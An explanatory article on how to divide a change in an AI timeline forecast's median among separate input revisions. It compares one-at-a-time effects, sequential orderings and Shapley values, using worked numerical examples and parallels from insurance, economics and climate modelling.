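# Attributing a change in a forecast median to individual input revisions

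## What it means to explain a shift in a forecast median

Shift attribution means dividing a change in a forecast among the separate revisions that caused it. Forecasters need it when they change several inputs of a model at once and readers want to know which change moved the headline figure. Insurers do the same to explain a change in profit, and labour economists to explain a change in wages. The task comes up often in forecasts of AI development, known in the field as timelines, because the teams that make them rework their models every few months and the dates can move by years.

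A timeline forecast gives a probability distribution over the date of a milestone, such as the point at which AI can do all of an AI company's coding. Most readers take away only the median, the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone an even chance of having arrived. Comparing an old forecast with a new one takes some care, because the numbers being compared may be different statistics. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) responds to press reports about the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The Guardian and three other newspapers had compared the group's old modal year, the single most likely year, with its new model's output when every input was set to its median. Those two statistics can differ widely even when nobody has revised anything. For one of the models behind the scenario, *Timelines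 Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gave a modal year of 2026 and a median of August 2027.

### How a timeline model produces a median

Many timeline models start from a gap in AI capability and the speed at which it will close. In a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson guessed that training AI to perform every task would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to perform 20% of them. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. Davidson then simulated how long the largest training run would take to grow by that factor, with rising investment and AI's contribution to research both speeding up growth. The median was three years, which implies average growth of roughly twentyfold a year.

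Nobody knows the true gap or growth rate, so the modeller gives each input a probability distribution. A Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws a random value for every input and calculates the arrival date those values imply. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which presents a website for Davidson's model, mentions a summary of 10,000 such draws. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on that website, gives 2045 as the median date for AI that could automate all cognitive labour. Later models, which use newer data, put comparable milestones much earlier.

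Lifland and Jurkovic's "time horizon extension" model is easier to follow by hand. Its milestone is the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The model tracks the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that they complete at a stated success rate. Lifland's inputs in April 2025 included these:

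| Input | Central value | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at 80% success, early 2025 | 15 minutes | a single fixed value |
| Time horizon that a superhuman coder needs | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Doubling time of the time horizon | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Lead of companies' internal systems over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

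Another input is a choice between three growth patterns. Lifland gave 45% to a constant doubling time, 45% to doublings that each take 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to doublings that each take 10% more time.

A run that draws every central value has to get from fifteen minutes to ten working years of 2,000 hours each, an 80,000-fold increase that requires a little over sixteen doublings. These take 73 months if each lasts 4.5 months, or 37 months if the first lasts 4.5 months and each one after it is 10% shorter than the last. The simulation also adds the time for cost and speed, lets AI accelerate research, and subtracts the lead of internal systems. Other runs draw a requirement of a few months, or of several centuries, so their dates vary widely.

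The median is the date by which half the runs have reached the milestone. In Lifland's version of this model it was August 2027, with 80% of the runs between October 2025 and 2039. A run that reaches the milestone in 2300 affects the median no more than one that reaches it in 2040, which is a large part of the median's appeal. If one run in twenty moved from 2040 to 2300, the average date would move 13 years later and the median would not change.

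### Three medians for one milestone

The AI Futures Project distinguishes three easily confused figures. The first is the Monte Carlo median, described above. The second is the date from a median-parameter run, which is a single run with every input set to its own median. The project warns that this date sometimes differs significantly from the Monte Carlo median. The third is the forecaster's all-things-considered median, which includes judgement-based adjustments to the model's result.

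A small example shows how the first two can differ. Suppose a milestone lies beyond two gaps, and each gap is equally likely to take 1, 3 or 10 months, independently of the other. Each gap has a median of 3 months, so the median-parameter run gives 6 months. The nine equally likely combinations give totals of 2, 4, 4, 6, 11, 11, 13, 13 and 20 months, so the median total is 11 months. It is higher because each gap can exceed its median by 7 months but fall short of it by only 2, and two gaps give two chances of a long delay.

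Real inputs are lopsided in the same way. In Lifland and Jurkovic's other model, "benchmarks and gaps", progress has to cross seven gaps in turn. Lifland put one of them, the time needed to become cheap and fast enough, at 6.9 months, with an 80% interval from 1 to 48. The simulation draws the gaps with a positive correlation, which should bring the sum of their medians closer to the median of their sum. The two would be equal if all the gaps were long or short together. The difference is not always large. A simple extrapolation in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave July or September 2027, depending on whether it included uncertainty in the parameters.

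The choice matters more for attribution than two months might suggest, because a median-parameter run cannot show the effect of some revisions. In May 2025 Lifland updated the time horizon model, and one change added uncertainty about how much of AI progress comes from software. Lifland listed a change in the central estimate separately. The added uncertainty moved the Monte Carlo median later by three months. If the new distribution was centred on the old value, a median-parameter run would have shown no effect.

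A forecaster's all-things-considered median includes adjustments made outside the model. In April 2025 Lifland's two models gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, while Lifland's own was 2030. By January 2026 Lifland's median for the automated coder, a related milestone for full automation of coding with less strict speed and cost requirements, was about 1.5 years later than the model's. For AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, it was 1.5 years earlier. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), such adjustments push the coding date back because of unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data, and speed up what follows because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. A forecaster who changes one of these adjustments changes the published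 median without changing any input. Rerunning the model can't measure that part of the change, so attribution to inputs starts with the Monte Carlo median.

### The counterfactual question

Attribution requires notation for unpublished forecasts in which only some inputs are revised. Let v(S) be the forecast median when the inputs in the set S take their new values or distributions and all others keep their old ones. Then v(∅) is the old median and, if N is the set of all revised inputs, v(N) is the new median. The shift to explain is v(N) − v(∅). Every other v(S) is a counterfactual, and finding it requires running the model. A rewritten equation can also count as an input, provided the program can still run with the old version.

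Explaining the difference between two people's forecasts from a shared model is the same problem, and the same notation covers it, with one forecaster's inputs in place of the old ones and the other's in place of the new. For example, a reader of the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) asked what accounted for the difference between Lifland's forecast and that of Daniel Kokotajlo, a colleague on the project, and how large each disagreement was.

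The question of how much of a shift one revision caused is naturally read as asking what the median would have been without that revision. But "without" is ambiguous, because it doesn't specify which of the other revisions are in place.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead describe a model small enough to show this on paper. It rests on coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers at AI companies. If u is today's uplift, A the uplift at which the automated coder arrives, and d the time in which the quantity (uplift − 1) doubles, then the wait is

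d × log₂[(A − 1) / (u − 1)].

Kokotajlo's medians in August 2026 were u = 2, d = 5 months and A = 20, which make the wait about 21 months. Now imagine a forecaster who starts from these numbers and revises two of them. Today's uplift drops to 1.2, the top of the range that the research organisation METR found in a study of AI-assisted coding. The doubling time drops to 3.5 months, the figure that the three authors derive from surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic. With each input fixed at one value all simulated runs coincide, so a single calculation gives v(S):

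| | Doubling time 5 months (old) | Doubling time 3.5 months (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift today 2 (old) | 21.2 months | 14.9 months |
| Uplift today 1.2 (new) | 32.8 months | 23.0 months |

The forecast median has moved from 21.2 months to 23.0 after revisions to the doubling time and the uplift. The effect of each revision depends on whether the other input has its old or new value. The new doubling time brings the milestone forward by a little over six months with the old uplift, and by nearly ten with the new one. The lower uplift delays the milestone by more than eleven months with the old doubling time, and by about eight with the new one. In each case both figures are exact, so more simulation would not show which one to use.

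This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one revision depends on which others the forecaster has already made. The doubling time is multiplied by the number of doublings remaining, and the lower uplift adds more than two doublings, so shortening the doubling time saves more time. Timeline models contain many such products, since they divide gaps by growth rates and multiply those rates by AI research speedups. Taking the median also introduces interactions, because the median of a sum does not generally equal the sum of the medians.

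The example also shows why percentages can mislead. The revisions move the median in opposite directions, each by several times the net shift of under two months. As a percentage, the doubling time's share of the delay would be minus several hundred per cent.

If the revisions don't interact, each has one effect, and the effects add up to the shift. Otherwise, the effect of revising an input can depend on which other inputs have already been revised. Each input then has two possible effects in the table, and 64 when a forecaster revises seven inputs. Changing inputs one at a time, changing them in sequence, and averaging over all sequences with Shapley values are three ways to reduce these effects to a single number per input.

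Published breakdowns do not always state which other changes were in place when each effect was measured. Lifland's May 2025 update had seven changes, and the appendix to *Timelines Forecast* lists the effect of each on the median. For the time horizon model, the largest effect was 13 months, from a better treatment of diminishing returns to software research. The seven effects add up to 21 months, but the median moved by 18. For the benchmarks-and-gaps model, they add up to 13 months, but the median moved by 15. Lifland attributes the mismatch to noise, since each effect comes from 5,000 simulations and is imprecise by a month or two. Seven errors of that size could easily produce a discrepancy of three months. Interaction between the changes could too, and a reader cannot tell the two explanations apart because the appendix does not specify which of the other six changes had been applied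 when Lifland measured each one.

### Sensitivity analysis and evidence

Sensitivity analysis resembles attribution and often uses the same runs, but it measures how the output responds when an input varies within one version of a forecast. For example, Lifland and Jurkovic note that moving the assumed ceiling of RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, by 0.25 points moves the date when AI systems reach that ceiling by around half a year. They also plot their forecasts without the research speedup from AI, an assumption that neither of them believes. Epoch AI lists a "superficial sensitivity analysis" of Davidson's parameters as a report separate from the Monte Carlo results.

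An input's contribution to a shift depends on how strongly the output responds to it and how far the input was revised. An input that dominates a sensitivity analysis therefore contributes nothing if nobody revised it. Multiplying the sensitivity by the size of the revision accounts for both factors, but inputs can interact, so the forecaster still has to choose the input values at which to measure the sensitivity. In the uplift model, shortening the doubling time by a month changes the output by 4.2 months when today's uplift is 2, and by 6.6 months when it is 1.2.

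A reader who asks why a forecast changed may want to know what news prompted the change, but news and inputs do not correspond one to one. In the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, was so impressive. Kokotajlo also shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because of results from newly measured models, including Opus 4.6. Even a perfect division of the shift between these two inputs would not give the effect of Opus 4.6, because the doubling time also changed for other reasons.

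Evidence can move a median even when nobody revises an input. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues inferred from a METR report that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. They left their model and its input distributions unchanged and kept only the simulated runs that matched this figure. Among those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher, roughly an AI that makes human researchers superfluous, was February 2027. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Requiring the runs to also match a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 made the median later. Filtering changes the mix of all the inputs together and makes them depend on one another, so one input can't be cleanly restored while the rest stay as they are. Crediting the shift to pieces of evidence is more natural here, although their effects can also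 depend on order.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to using METR's report, which concerns the automation of AI research, as evidence about when AI will reach later milestones. The AI Futures Project models the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that matches top experts in every field as one more stage of AI research, so a faster pace today also brings the later milestone closer. Tadepalli argues that people with long timelines usually dispute exactly that step, because they expect the need for things like data from fields outside AI to delay it, and that METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds. A calculation of v(S) assumes the link between the two milestones, so it cannot settle whether the later date should have moved.

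## A three-input example: changing inputs one at a time and in sequence

Consider a milestone that AI will reach once effective compute has grown by a given amount. Let G be that gap in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Effective compute grows by c orders of magnitude a year because companies use more hardware, and by another a because algorithms improve. The wait until the milestone, in years, is

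T = G / (c + a).

The numbers in this example are hypothetical, and both forecasts start from the same day. In the old forecast, the gap G is 12 and the growth rates c and a are 0.6 and 0.4, so the wait is 12 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 12 years. The forecaster halves the gap to 6 and lowers both growth rates to 0.2, so the new wait is 6 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 15 years. Every input has a single value, so the median is the result of the formula.

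The shift to explain is three years. The smaller gap brings the milestone closer and the slower growth pushes it back. Each input can have its old or its new value, which makes eight possible forecasts:

| Inputs with new values | Calculation | v(S), in years |
|---|---|---|
| none | 12 / (0.6 + 0.4) | 12 |
| G | 6 / (0.6 + 0.4) | 6 |
| c | 12 / (0.2 + 0.4) | 20 |
| a | 12 / (0.6 + 0.2) | 15 |
| G and c | 6 / (0.2 + 0.4) | 10 |
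| G and a | 6 / (0.6 + 0.2) | 7.5 |
| c and a | 12 / (0.2 + 0.2) | 30 |
| all three | 6 / (0.2 + 0.2) | 15 |

Climate modellers use the same arrangement. *Multi-variate factorisation of numerical simulations* (Lunt, Chandan and colleagues, 2021) discusses how to explain why the Pliocene, about three million years ago, was warmer than the pre-industrial period. Carbon dioxide, ice sheets and vegetation can each be in their pre-industrial or Pliocene state, which gives eight simulations, and the paper places these at the corners of a cube. Moving along an edge changes one variable. A path along three edges, from the corner where all three variables are pre-industrial to the corner where all three are Pliocene, changes them one at a time in some order.

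### Revising or restoring one input

The swap-in effects are the changes along the three edges that leave the old forecast's corner. To find them, the forecaster starts from the old forecast and revises one input at a time, restoring its old value before revising the next. The swap-out effects are the changes along the three edges that arrive at the new forecast's corner. To find these, the forecaster starts from the new forecast and returns each input to its old value while keeping the other two revised.

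| Input | Swap-in effect | Swap-out effect |
|---|---|---|
| G | 6 − 12 = −6 | 15 − 30 = −15 |
| c | 20 − 12 = +8 | 15 − 7.5 = +7.5 |
| a | 15 − 12 = +3 | 15 − 10 = +5 |
| Sum of effects | +5 | −2.5 |
| Actual shift | +3 | +3 |
| Residual | −2 | +5.5 |

The gap's effect differs most between the columns. Halving the gap always halves the wait, from 12 years to 6 at the old growth rates and from 30 to 15 at the new ones. The ranking of the inputs also changes. Compute growth has the largest swap-in effect, but the gap's swap-out effect is twice that of compute growth.

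Swap-in effects suit a reader who holds the old forecast and is considering one revision on its own. A reader who accepts the revision to compute growth but neither of the other changes should move their median from 12 years to 20. Swap-out effects suit a reader who accepts the new forecast except for one revision. If that reader rejects the smaller gap, their median should be 30 years. Readers of an update to a timeline model are more often in this second position, because they have the new median in front of them and want to know how much it depends on an assumption they doubt.

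The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report*, on the finances of the main US public pension and disability programme, contains a clearly labelled swap-in effect. The programme's projected 75-year balance worsened from −3.82% of taxable payroll in the previous year's report to −4.42%. According to the trustees, the balance would have worsened by 0.07 percentage points even if the law, data, assumptions and methods had stayed the same, because the 75-year period now begins and ends a year later. A forecaster who quotes a wait instead of a date must make a similar adjustment, since after a year without revisions a 12-year wait becomes an 11-year wait.

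Neither column in the table adds up to three years. The residuals come from interactions between the inputs, not from calculation errors or a missing fourth revision. *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects* (Biewen, 2012) proposes calculating these interactions separately. Lowering both growth rates adds 18 years, 7 more than the sum of their separate effects (8 and 3 years). Revising the gap together with compute growth gives 4 years less than the sum of their separate effects, and revising it together with algorithmic growth gives 1.5 years less. The remaining −3.5 years appear only when all three inputs change. The four interactions add up to the swap-in residual of −2 years. A small residual can therefore hide large interactions that cancel, and a residual of zero would not prove that the inputs act independently.

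Biewen recommends publishing the interactions separately. If two people can achieve something only by working together, it makes no sense to ask what percentage each contributed, and Biewen thinks many economic questions are partly of this kind. The argument holds here, because the eight forecasts don't determine how to divide the 7 years that the two growth rates add jointly. Publishing the interactions is informative for two or three inputs but not for many more, since seven revisions have 120 possible interactions. The figures also generally change when measured from the final state instead of the initial one, as Lunt and colleagues note, so "why is the new forecast later?" and "why was the old forecast earlier?" would get different answers.

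Life insurers in Germany, for example, can't leave a residual. They have to split their surplus into the parts that come from demographic trends, investment success and administration costs, and most of the surplus belongs to policyholders. Jetses and Christiansen (2021), in *A General Surplus Decomposition Principle in Life Insurance*, point out that one-at-a-time methods avoid choosing an order but produce parts that don't add up to the total. An insurer needs them to add up in order to distribute the money.

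### Six orders, six sets of figures

Sequential substitution solves the problem of the residual. The forecaster revises one input, keeps the new value, and goes on to the next, crediting each input with the change at its own step. Three inputs allow six orders:

| Order | Forecast after each step | Credit to G | Credit to c | Credit to a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G, c, a | 12 → 6 → 10 → 15 | −6 | +4 | +5 |
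| G, a, c | 12 → 6 → 7.5 → 15 | −6 | +7.5 | +1.5 |
| c, G, a | 12 → 20 → 10 → 15 | −10 | +8 | +5 |
| c, a, G | 12 → 20 → 30 → 15 | −15 | +8 | +10 |
| a, G, c | 12 → 15 → 7.5 → 15 | −7.5 | +7.5 | +3 |
| a, c, G | 12 → 15 → 30 → 15 | −15 | +15 | +3 |

The credits in every row add up to +3. In the order G, c, a, for instance, the sum is

(6 − 12) + (10 − 6) + (15 − 10) = 15 − 12.

The 6 and the 10 each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This is a telescoping sum. The same happens with any model and any number of inputs, because each step starts from the forecast where the previous one ended. Only the old and new forecasts remain, and these are the same whatever order the inputs are changed in. Risk managers call the method a waterfall, according to Flaig and Junike (2023) in *Profit and loss attribution*.

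The fact that the credits add up exactly is therefore no evidence that they are right. *Forecast Decomposition* describes a function in DSGE.jl, a software package for macroeconomic models, that divides the difference between an old and a new forecast into data revisions, news and re-estimated parameters. Users can turn on a check that the parts add up to the total. The check helps catch programming mistakes, but all six rows in the three-input example would pass it.

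Each input's credit depends heavily on the order in which the inputs are changed. The credit for G ranges from −6 to −15 years, for c from +4 to +15, and for a from +1.5 to +10. In all six orders, the smaller gap shortens the wait and both growth revisions lengthen it, but the order affects which growth revision gets more credit. In the order c, a, G, algorithmic growth gets more credit than compute growth, even though compute growth fell by twice as much.

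An input that comes first always gets its swap-in effect, and one that comes last gets its swap-out effect. An input in the middle can get an effect outside the range between those two figures. Compute growth has a swap-in effect of +8 and a swap-out effect of +7.5, but in the middle of a sequence it can get +4 or +15. A forecaster who calculated only the first two figures would wrongly conclude that order hardly matters for this input. The smaller gap halves the delay from slower compute growth, while slower algorithmic growth nearly doubles it. With both revisions in place, the two influences almost cancel.

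Biewen found the same kind of variation in German data. Income inequality rose between 1999/2000 and 2005/2006, and Biewen divided the rise among changes in households' labour market returns, changes in the tax system, and everything else. Depending on the order, labour market returns accounted for between 22% and 35% of the rise and taxes for between 13% and 28%. The labour market changes moved more people to the bottom of the income distribution, where they usually pay no income tax. A tax reform that comes after this step in the calculation affects fewer people, so less of the rise is attributed to it.

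An input can also get no credit even though it affected the result. Flaig and Junike describe a European who invests in the S&P 500, a US share index, and hedges the original value of the investment against changes in the dollar. If the exchange rate moves while share prices don't change, the hedge cancels the effect exactly, so the exchange rate gets no credit if it comes first in the sequence. With their figures for 2003, when shares rose and the dollar fell, the exchange rate gets a loss of about 37 euros if it comes second, because the hedge did not cover the gain on the shares. The investor lost that money to the falling dollar in either order, so a zero at the first step means only that the input had no effect by itself.

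### Reasons for choosing one order

*Sequential decompositions at their limit* (Junike, Stier and Christiansen, 2023) points out that d revised inputs can be changed in d! orders, so the seven changes in Lifland's May 2025 update can be made in 5,040 orders. *On the decomposition of an insurer's profits and losses* (Christiansen, 2021) calls this dependence on order the main disadvantage of sequential updating. A forecaster can average each input's contribution over all the orders, which gives Shapley shares, or divide the revisions into many small steps. A forecaster who publishes results for only one order needs a reason for choosing it.

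The dates of the revisions can supply an order. Suppose the forecaster lowered compute growth in March, halved the gap in June and lowered algorithmic growth in September, and published a forecast each time. Readers saw the wait go from 12 years to 20, then to 10 and then to 15. The order c, G, a reproduces this sequence, so it is the right choice for a history of the forecast. It is a weaker guide to how much each revision mattered, because the timing may be accidental. If the evidence about the gap had arrived in January, the same revision would have shortened the wait by 6 years instead of 10.

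A causal order puts causes before their consequences. For example, smoking can raise the rate of low birth weight, which then affects a child's later health. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* calls smoking's effect through birth weight an indirect effect. Timeline inputs can also affect one another. Slower hardware growth might reduce the number of experiments researchers can run, which would slow improvement in algorithms too.

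Placing c before a does not capture such a link. In the order c, a, G, compute growth gets +8 because algorithmic growth keeps its old value during that step, and the effect of the later fall in a is credited entirely to a. Weitze (2025), in *Causal Attribution Bounds*, separates calculations that hold the other cause fixed from calculations that let it respond. If algorithmic growth fell only because compute growth did, both would have kept their old values without the hardware slowdown. With those values and the smaller gap, the forecast is 6 years, so the slowdown added 9 years to the new forecast, not the 7.5 years of the swap-out effect. This reasoning applies only if one revision follows from the other. A forecaster who lowered algorithmic growth because of separate evidence would have lowered it even without the slowdown.

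Many modellers rerun their program after each edit, so the order of the code changes is the easiest to use. The resulting figures document how the model developed and help colleagues find bugs. The code can also rule out some orders. If the old model had a single growth rate, the forecaster has to split it into c and a before revising a on its own, so v(S) is undefined when S includes the revision to a but not the split. This justifies excluding the impossible orders, but several others may remain.

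Analysts often choose an order out of convenience or custom. Economists who use tables of trade between industries to explain changes in output have commonly relied on two "polar" decompositions, one of which takes the factors in the reverse order of the other (Muradov 2021). Muradov cites earlier work that found no reason to prefer any particular pair. In the three-input example, the orders G, c, a and a, c, G form such a pair. They give algorithmic growth +5 and +3 years, but the full range is +1.5 to +10 years.

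Forecasters who are free to choose the order can also pick the one that best supports their argument, and Weitze warns that relying on a single method can allow strategic reporting. A forecaster who wanted to blame the delay on a shortage of hardware could choose the order a, c, G and report that slower compute growth added 15 years. Someone who wanted to play the shortage down could choose G, c, a and report 4 years, and both figures would be arithmetically correct.

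A reader can't use a published credit without knowing the order in which the inputs were changed. Suppose a reader rejects the revision to compute growth and wants the new forecast without it, which is 7.5 years. If the forecaster used the order G, c, a, the published credit is +4, and subtracting it from 15 gives 11 years. With the order a, c, G, the credit is +15, and subtracting it puts the milestone at today's date. The subtraction works only if compute growth was changed last, and a reader can't tell that from a list of credits alone.

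Disclosure takes little space. A line such as "12 → 6 → 10 → 15, revising G, c and a in turn" gives the order and four of the eight values of v(S). For swap-in effects, naming the baseline is enough. In the sensitivity appendix to the Social Security Administration's *2020 OASDI Trustees Report* (2020), for example, the trustees state that they start from their intermediate projection and vary one assumption within it.

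Forecasters can also show how much the credits depend on the order they choose. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, commend two economists who used one order in their main text and reported results for several others. Weitze would go further and publish the minimum and maximum credit for each cause. Weitze works this out for two causes, and a natural counterpart for three inputs is the range of each input's credit over the six orders. The ends of different ranges can't be freely combined, because compute growth gets +15 only in an order where the gap gets −15. Weitze adds that a wide range need not matter to a decision-maker who can work out the best option directly. For example, a company planning for the milestone needs the 15 years, and perhaps the forecast under other assumptions, but not the credits.

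### When the order does not matter

Biewen proves that all orders give the same credits only if every interaction is zero. An additive model meets this condition. If the total wait is the sum of three successive stages of development, lengthening one stage by two years adds two years to the total whether or not the forecaster has already changed the others. The condition can also hold for some inputs and not for others. Audoly and colleagues work through a formula in which one variable stands alone and two others are multiplied together. Only the effects of the two multiplied variables depend on the order. A fixed delay added to the end of the three-input model, say for testing and deployment, would also have the same effect in every order.

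Models that only multiply and divide become additive in logarithms. For the three-input model,

ln T = ln G − ln(c + a).

Halving the gap halves the wait in all six orders, so its contribution in logarithms is always ln 0.5, or about −0.69. In years, its credit is −6, −7.5, −10 or −15, depending on whether the wait was 12, 15, 20 or 30 years before the gap was halved. The contributions of c and a still depend on the order when measured in logarithms, because the model adds c and a together before dividing. Slower compute growth multiplies the wait by 1.67 if it comes before the change in algorithms and by 2 if it comes after.

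The forecaster can avoid this problem by treating total growth as one input, which falls from 1.0 to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. The model is then purely multiplicative. The smaller gap multiplies the wait by 0.5 and slower growth multiplies it by 2.5. Their product, 1.25, exactly accounts for the change from 12 years to 15. However, this method does not divide the effect of slower growth between hardware and algorithms. The calculation must also use the wait rather than the calendar year, because the logarithm of 2041 has no useful meaning here.

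Readers usually want years, but converting the factors back into years is again difficult. Dividing the three-year shift in proportion to the logarithms attributes −9.3 years to the gap and +12.3 to growth. These figures sum to the full shift and don't depend on the order of the changes. But no two of the eight forecasts differ by 9.3 years, so that figure can't be used to predict how the forecast would move if the forecaster changed the gap.

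Even when a model only adds its inputs, the change in a Monte Carlo median attributed to each revision can depend on the order of the revisions. In the earlier example, each of the two gaps is equally likely to last 1, 3 or 10 months. Suppose the old forecast fixed both at exactly 3 months, giving a median total of 6. If the forecaster makes one gap uncertain, the possible totals are 4, 6 and 13 months, and the median is still 6. Making the other gap uncertain too raises the median to 11. The first revision therefore gets no credit and the second gets all five months, whichever gap is revised first.

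The order also does not matter if each revision shifts every draw of an input by the same amount in an additive model, or by the same factor in a multiplicative model, because the whole distribution of results then shifts with it. Nor does it matter in an additive model if the inputs are independent and symmetric around their medians, because the median of the sum then equals the sum of the medians. Revisions to timeline models do not always meet these conditions. For example, Lifland added uncertainty about software progress, which changed the width of a distribution, so the effect on the median might have been larger or smaller if the revision had come at another point in the sequence.

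## The same example with Shapley values

A forecaster with no reason to prefer one of the six orders in the three-input example can average each input's credits over all of them. This average is the input's Shapley share, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who published the rule in 1953 as a way to divide a group's gains from cooperating among its players. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described a player's value as the amount the player can expect to add to a randomly formed coalition. In a forecast, the players are the revised inputs, and a coalition is the set of revisions already in place. An input's contribution is the change in the median when the forecaster revises it.

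Shubik (1984), in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, recalls suggesting in 1962 that a decentralised firm could assign costs by treating Shapley's axioms as accounting conventions. Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, made Shapley's rule a common framework for dividing up measures such as inequality. Economists have since applied it to disability insurance, home ownership and racial differences in wealth, according to Audoly and colleagues, who still consider it underused.

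### Calculating the shares

With n revised inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set. Here |S| is the number of inputs in S, and n! is the number of ways to order n inputs. The second bracket is the effect of revising i after the inputs in S. The fraction in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. Among the six orders of three inputs, each input comes first twice, second once after each of the others, and last twice, so the weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3.

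| Input | First (weight 1/3) | Second (weight 1/6 each) | Last (weight 1/3) | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | −6 | −10 after c, −7.5 after a | −15 | −9.92 |
| c | +8 | +4 after G, +15 after a | +7.5 | +8.33 |
| a | +3 | +1.5 after G, +10 after c | +5 | +4.58 |

For the gap, the calculation is

−6/3 − 10/6 − 7.5/6 − 15/3 = −9.92 years.

The three shares add up to +3 years, apart from rounding. They must, because the credits in each order do.

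The interactions that Biewen recommends publishing give the same shares by another route. Each input keeps its swap-in effect and takes an equal part of every interaction it is involved in:

| Effect | Size in years | Part for G | Part for c | Part for a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G alone | −6 | −6 | | |
| c alone | +8 | | +8 | |
| a alone | +3 | | | +3 |
| G with c | −4 | −2 | −2 | |
| G with a | −1.5 | −0.75 | | −0.75 |
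| c with a | +7 | | +3.5 | +3.5 |
| All three | −3.5 | −1.17 | −1.17 | −1.17 |
| Total | +3 | −9.92 | +8.33 | +4.58 |

Audoly and colleagues find the same equal split in a formula that multiplies two variables, where each variable gets half of the product term. Splitting the joint effect equally is a convention, so using Shapley's rule does not resolve Biewen's objection to dividing joint achievements. The two growth rates each get 3.5 years from their interaction, even though compute growth fell by twice as much as algorithmic growth.

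### The axioms and the uniqueness theorem

The usual case for the rule rests on four axioms. Applied to forecast revisions, they are:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the shift in the median.
- Symmetry: two revisions get equal shares if they have the same effect as each other whichever of the remaining revisions are in place.
- Nullity: a revision gets nothing if it never moves the median, whatever else the forecaster has revised.
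- Additivity: if v is the sum of two other functions, each input's share of v is the sum of its shares of those two functions.

Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists only three, because its version of efficiency includes nullity.

An input that has no effect by itself can still get a nonzero share, because nullity guarantees a zero share only for inputs that have no effect in any combination. In Flaig and Junike's currency-hedge example, the exchange rate is assigned zero if it comes first and a loss of about 37 euros if it comes second, so its Shapley share is the average of the two, a loss of about 18 euros. Flaig and Junike print a gain of 20.45 euros, which does not follow from their formula.

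Symmetry rules out any single fixed order. If both growth rates had fallen by 0.3, instead of by 0.4 and 0.2, their effects would be identical in every combination, and each would get a Shapley share of +6.4 years. The order c, a, G would give +5.1 years to compute growth and +12.9 to algorithmic growth, only because compute growth came first.

Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four axioms for every possible v. The table of interactions illustrates the main idea of the proof. Any eight forecasts can be broken down into the old median plus seven effects like those in the table, each of which appears only when the forecaster has revised all the inputs involved. The effect of G with c, for example, is −4 years. Nullity gives a none of it, symmetry gives G and c equal parts, and efficiency makes each part −2 years. The same reasoning determines how the other six effects are divided,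 and additivity lets the forecaster add up the results, so the axioms allow only one set of shares.

The theorem covers only rules that use nothing but the eight values of v(S). If a forecaster also runs the model with intermediate values, such as a gap of 9, infinitely many methods satisfy the same four axioms, as *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out. *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, 1995) shows which extra conditions narrow the choice. If an input's units must not affect the shares, and a participant who demands more must never pay less, only averages over orders remain, with equal or unequal weights. A different set of conditions leads to the Aumann-Shapley method, which moves all the inputs together in small steps.

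Additivity is the axiom most open to dispute for a forecast median. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who called it "not nearly so innocent as the other two". A sum of two games often has no clear meaning. In a forecast, a total wait can be the sum of several stages, but medians do not add up in the same way. In the earlier example where two fixed gaps become uncertain, neither gap's own median changes, so dividing the change gap by gap would give each revision a share of zero. But the median total rises by five months, and each revision gets a Shapley share of 2.5 months. This doesn't violate additivity, because the median total is not the sum of the two medians, but it means the axiom has little bearing on such a model. Additivity would be more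 useful for a mean, since the forecaster could calculate shares within each simulated run and average them.

Simply dropping additivity would not help much. Kumar and colleagues describe a rule that satisfies the other three axioms by giving nothing to inputs with no effect and dividing the total equally among the rest. Here it would give each input +1 year, so the smaller gap would appear to delay the milestone, even though it brings the milestone closer in every combination.

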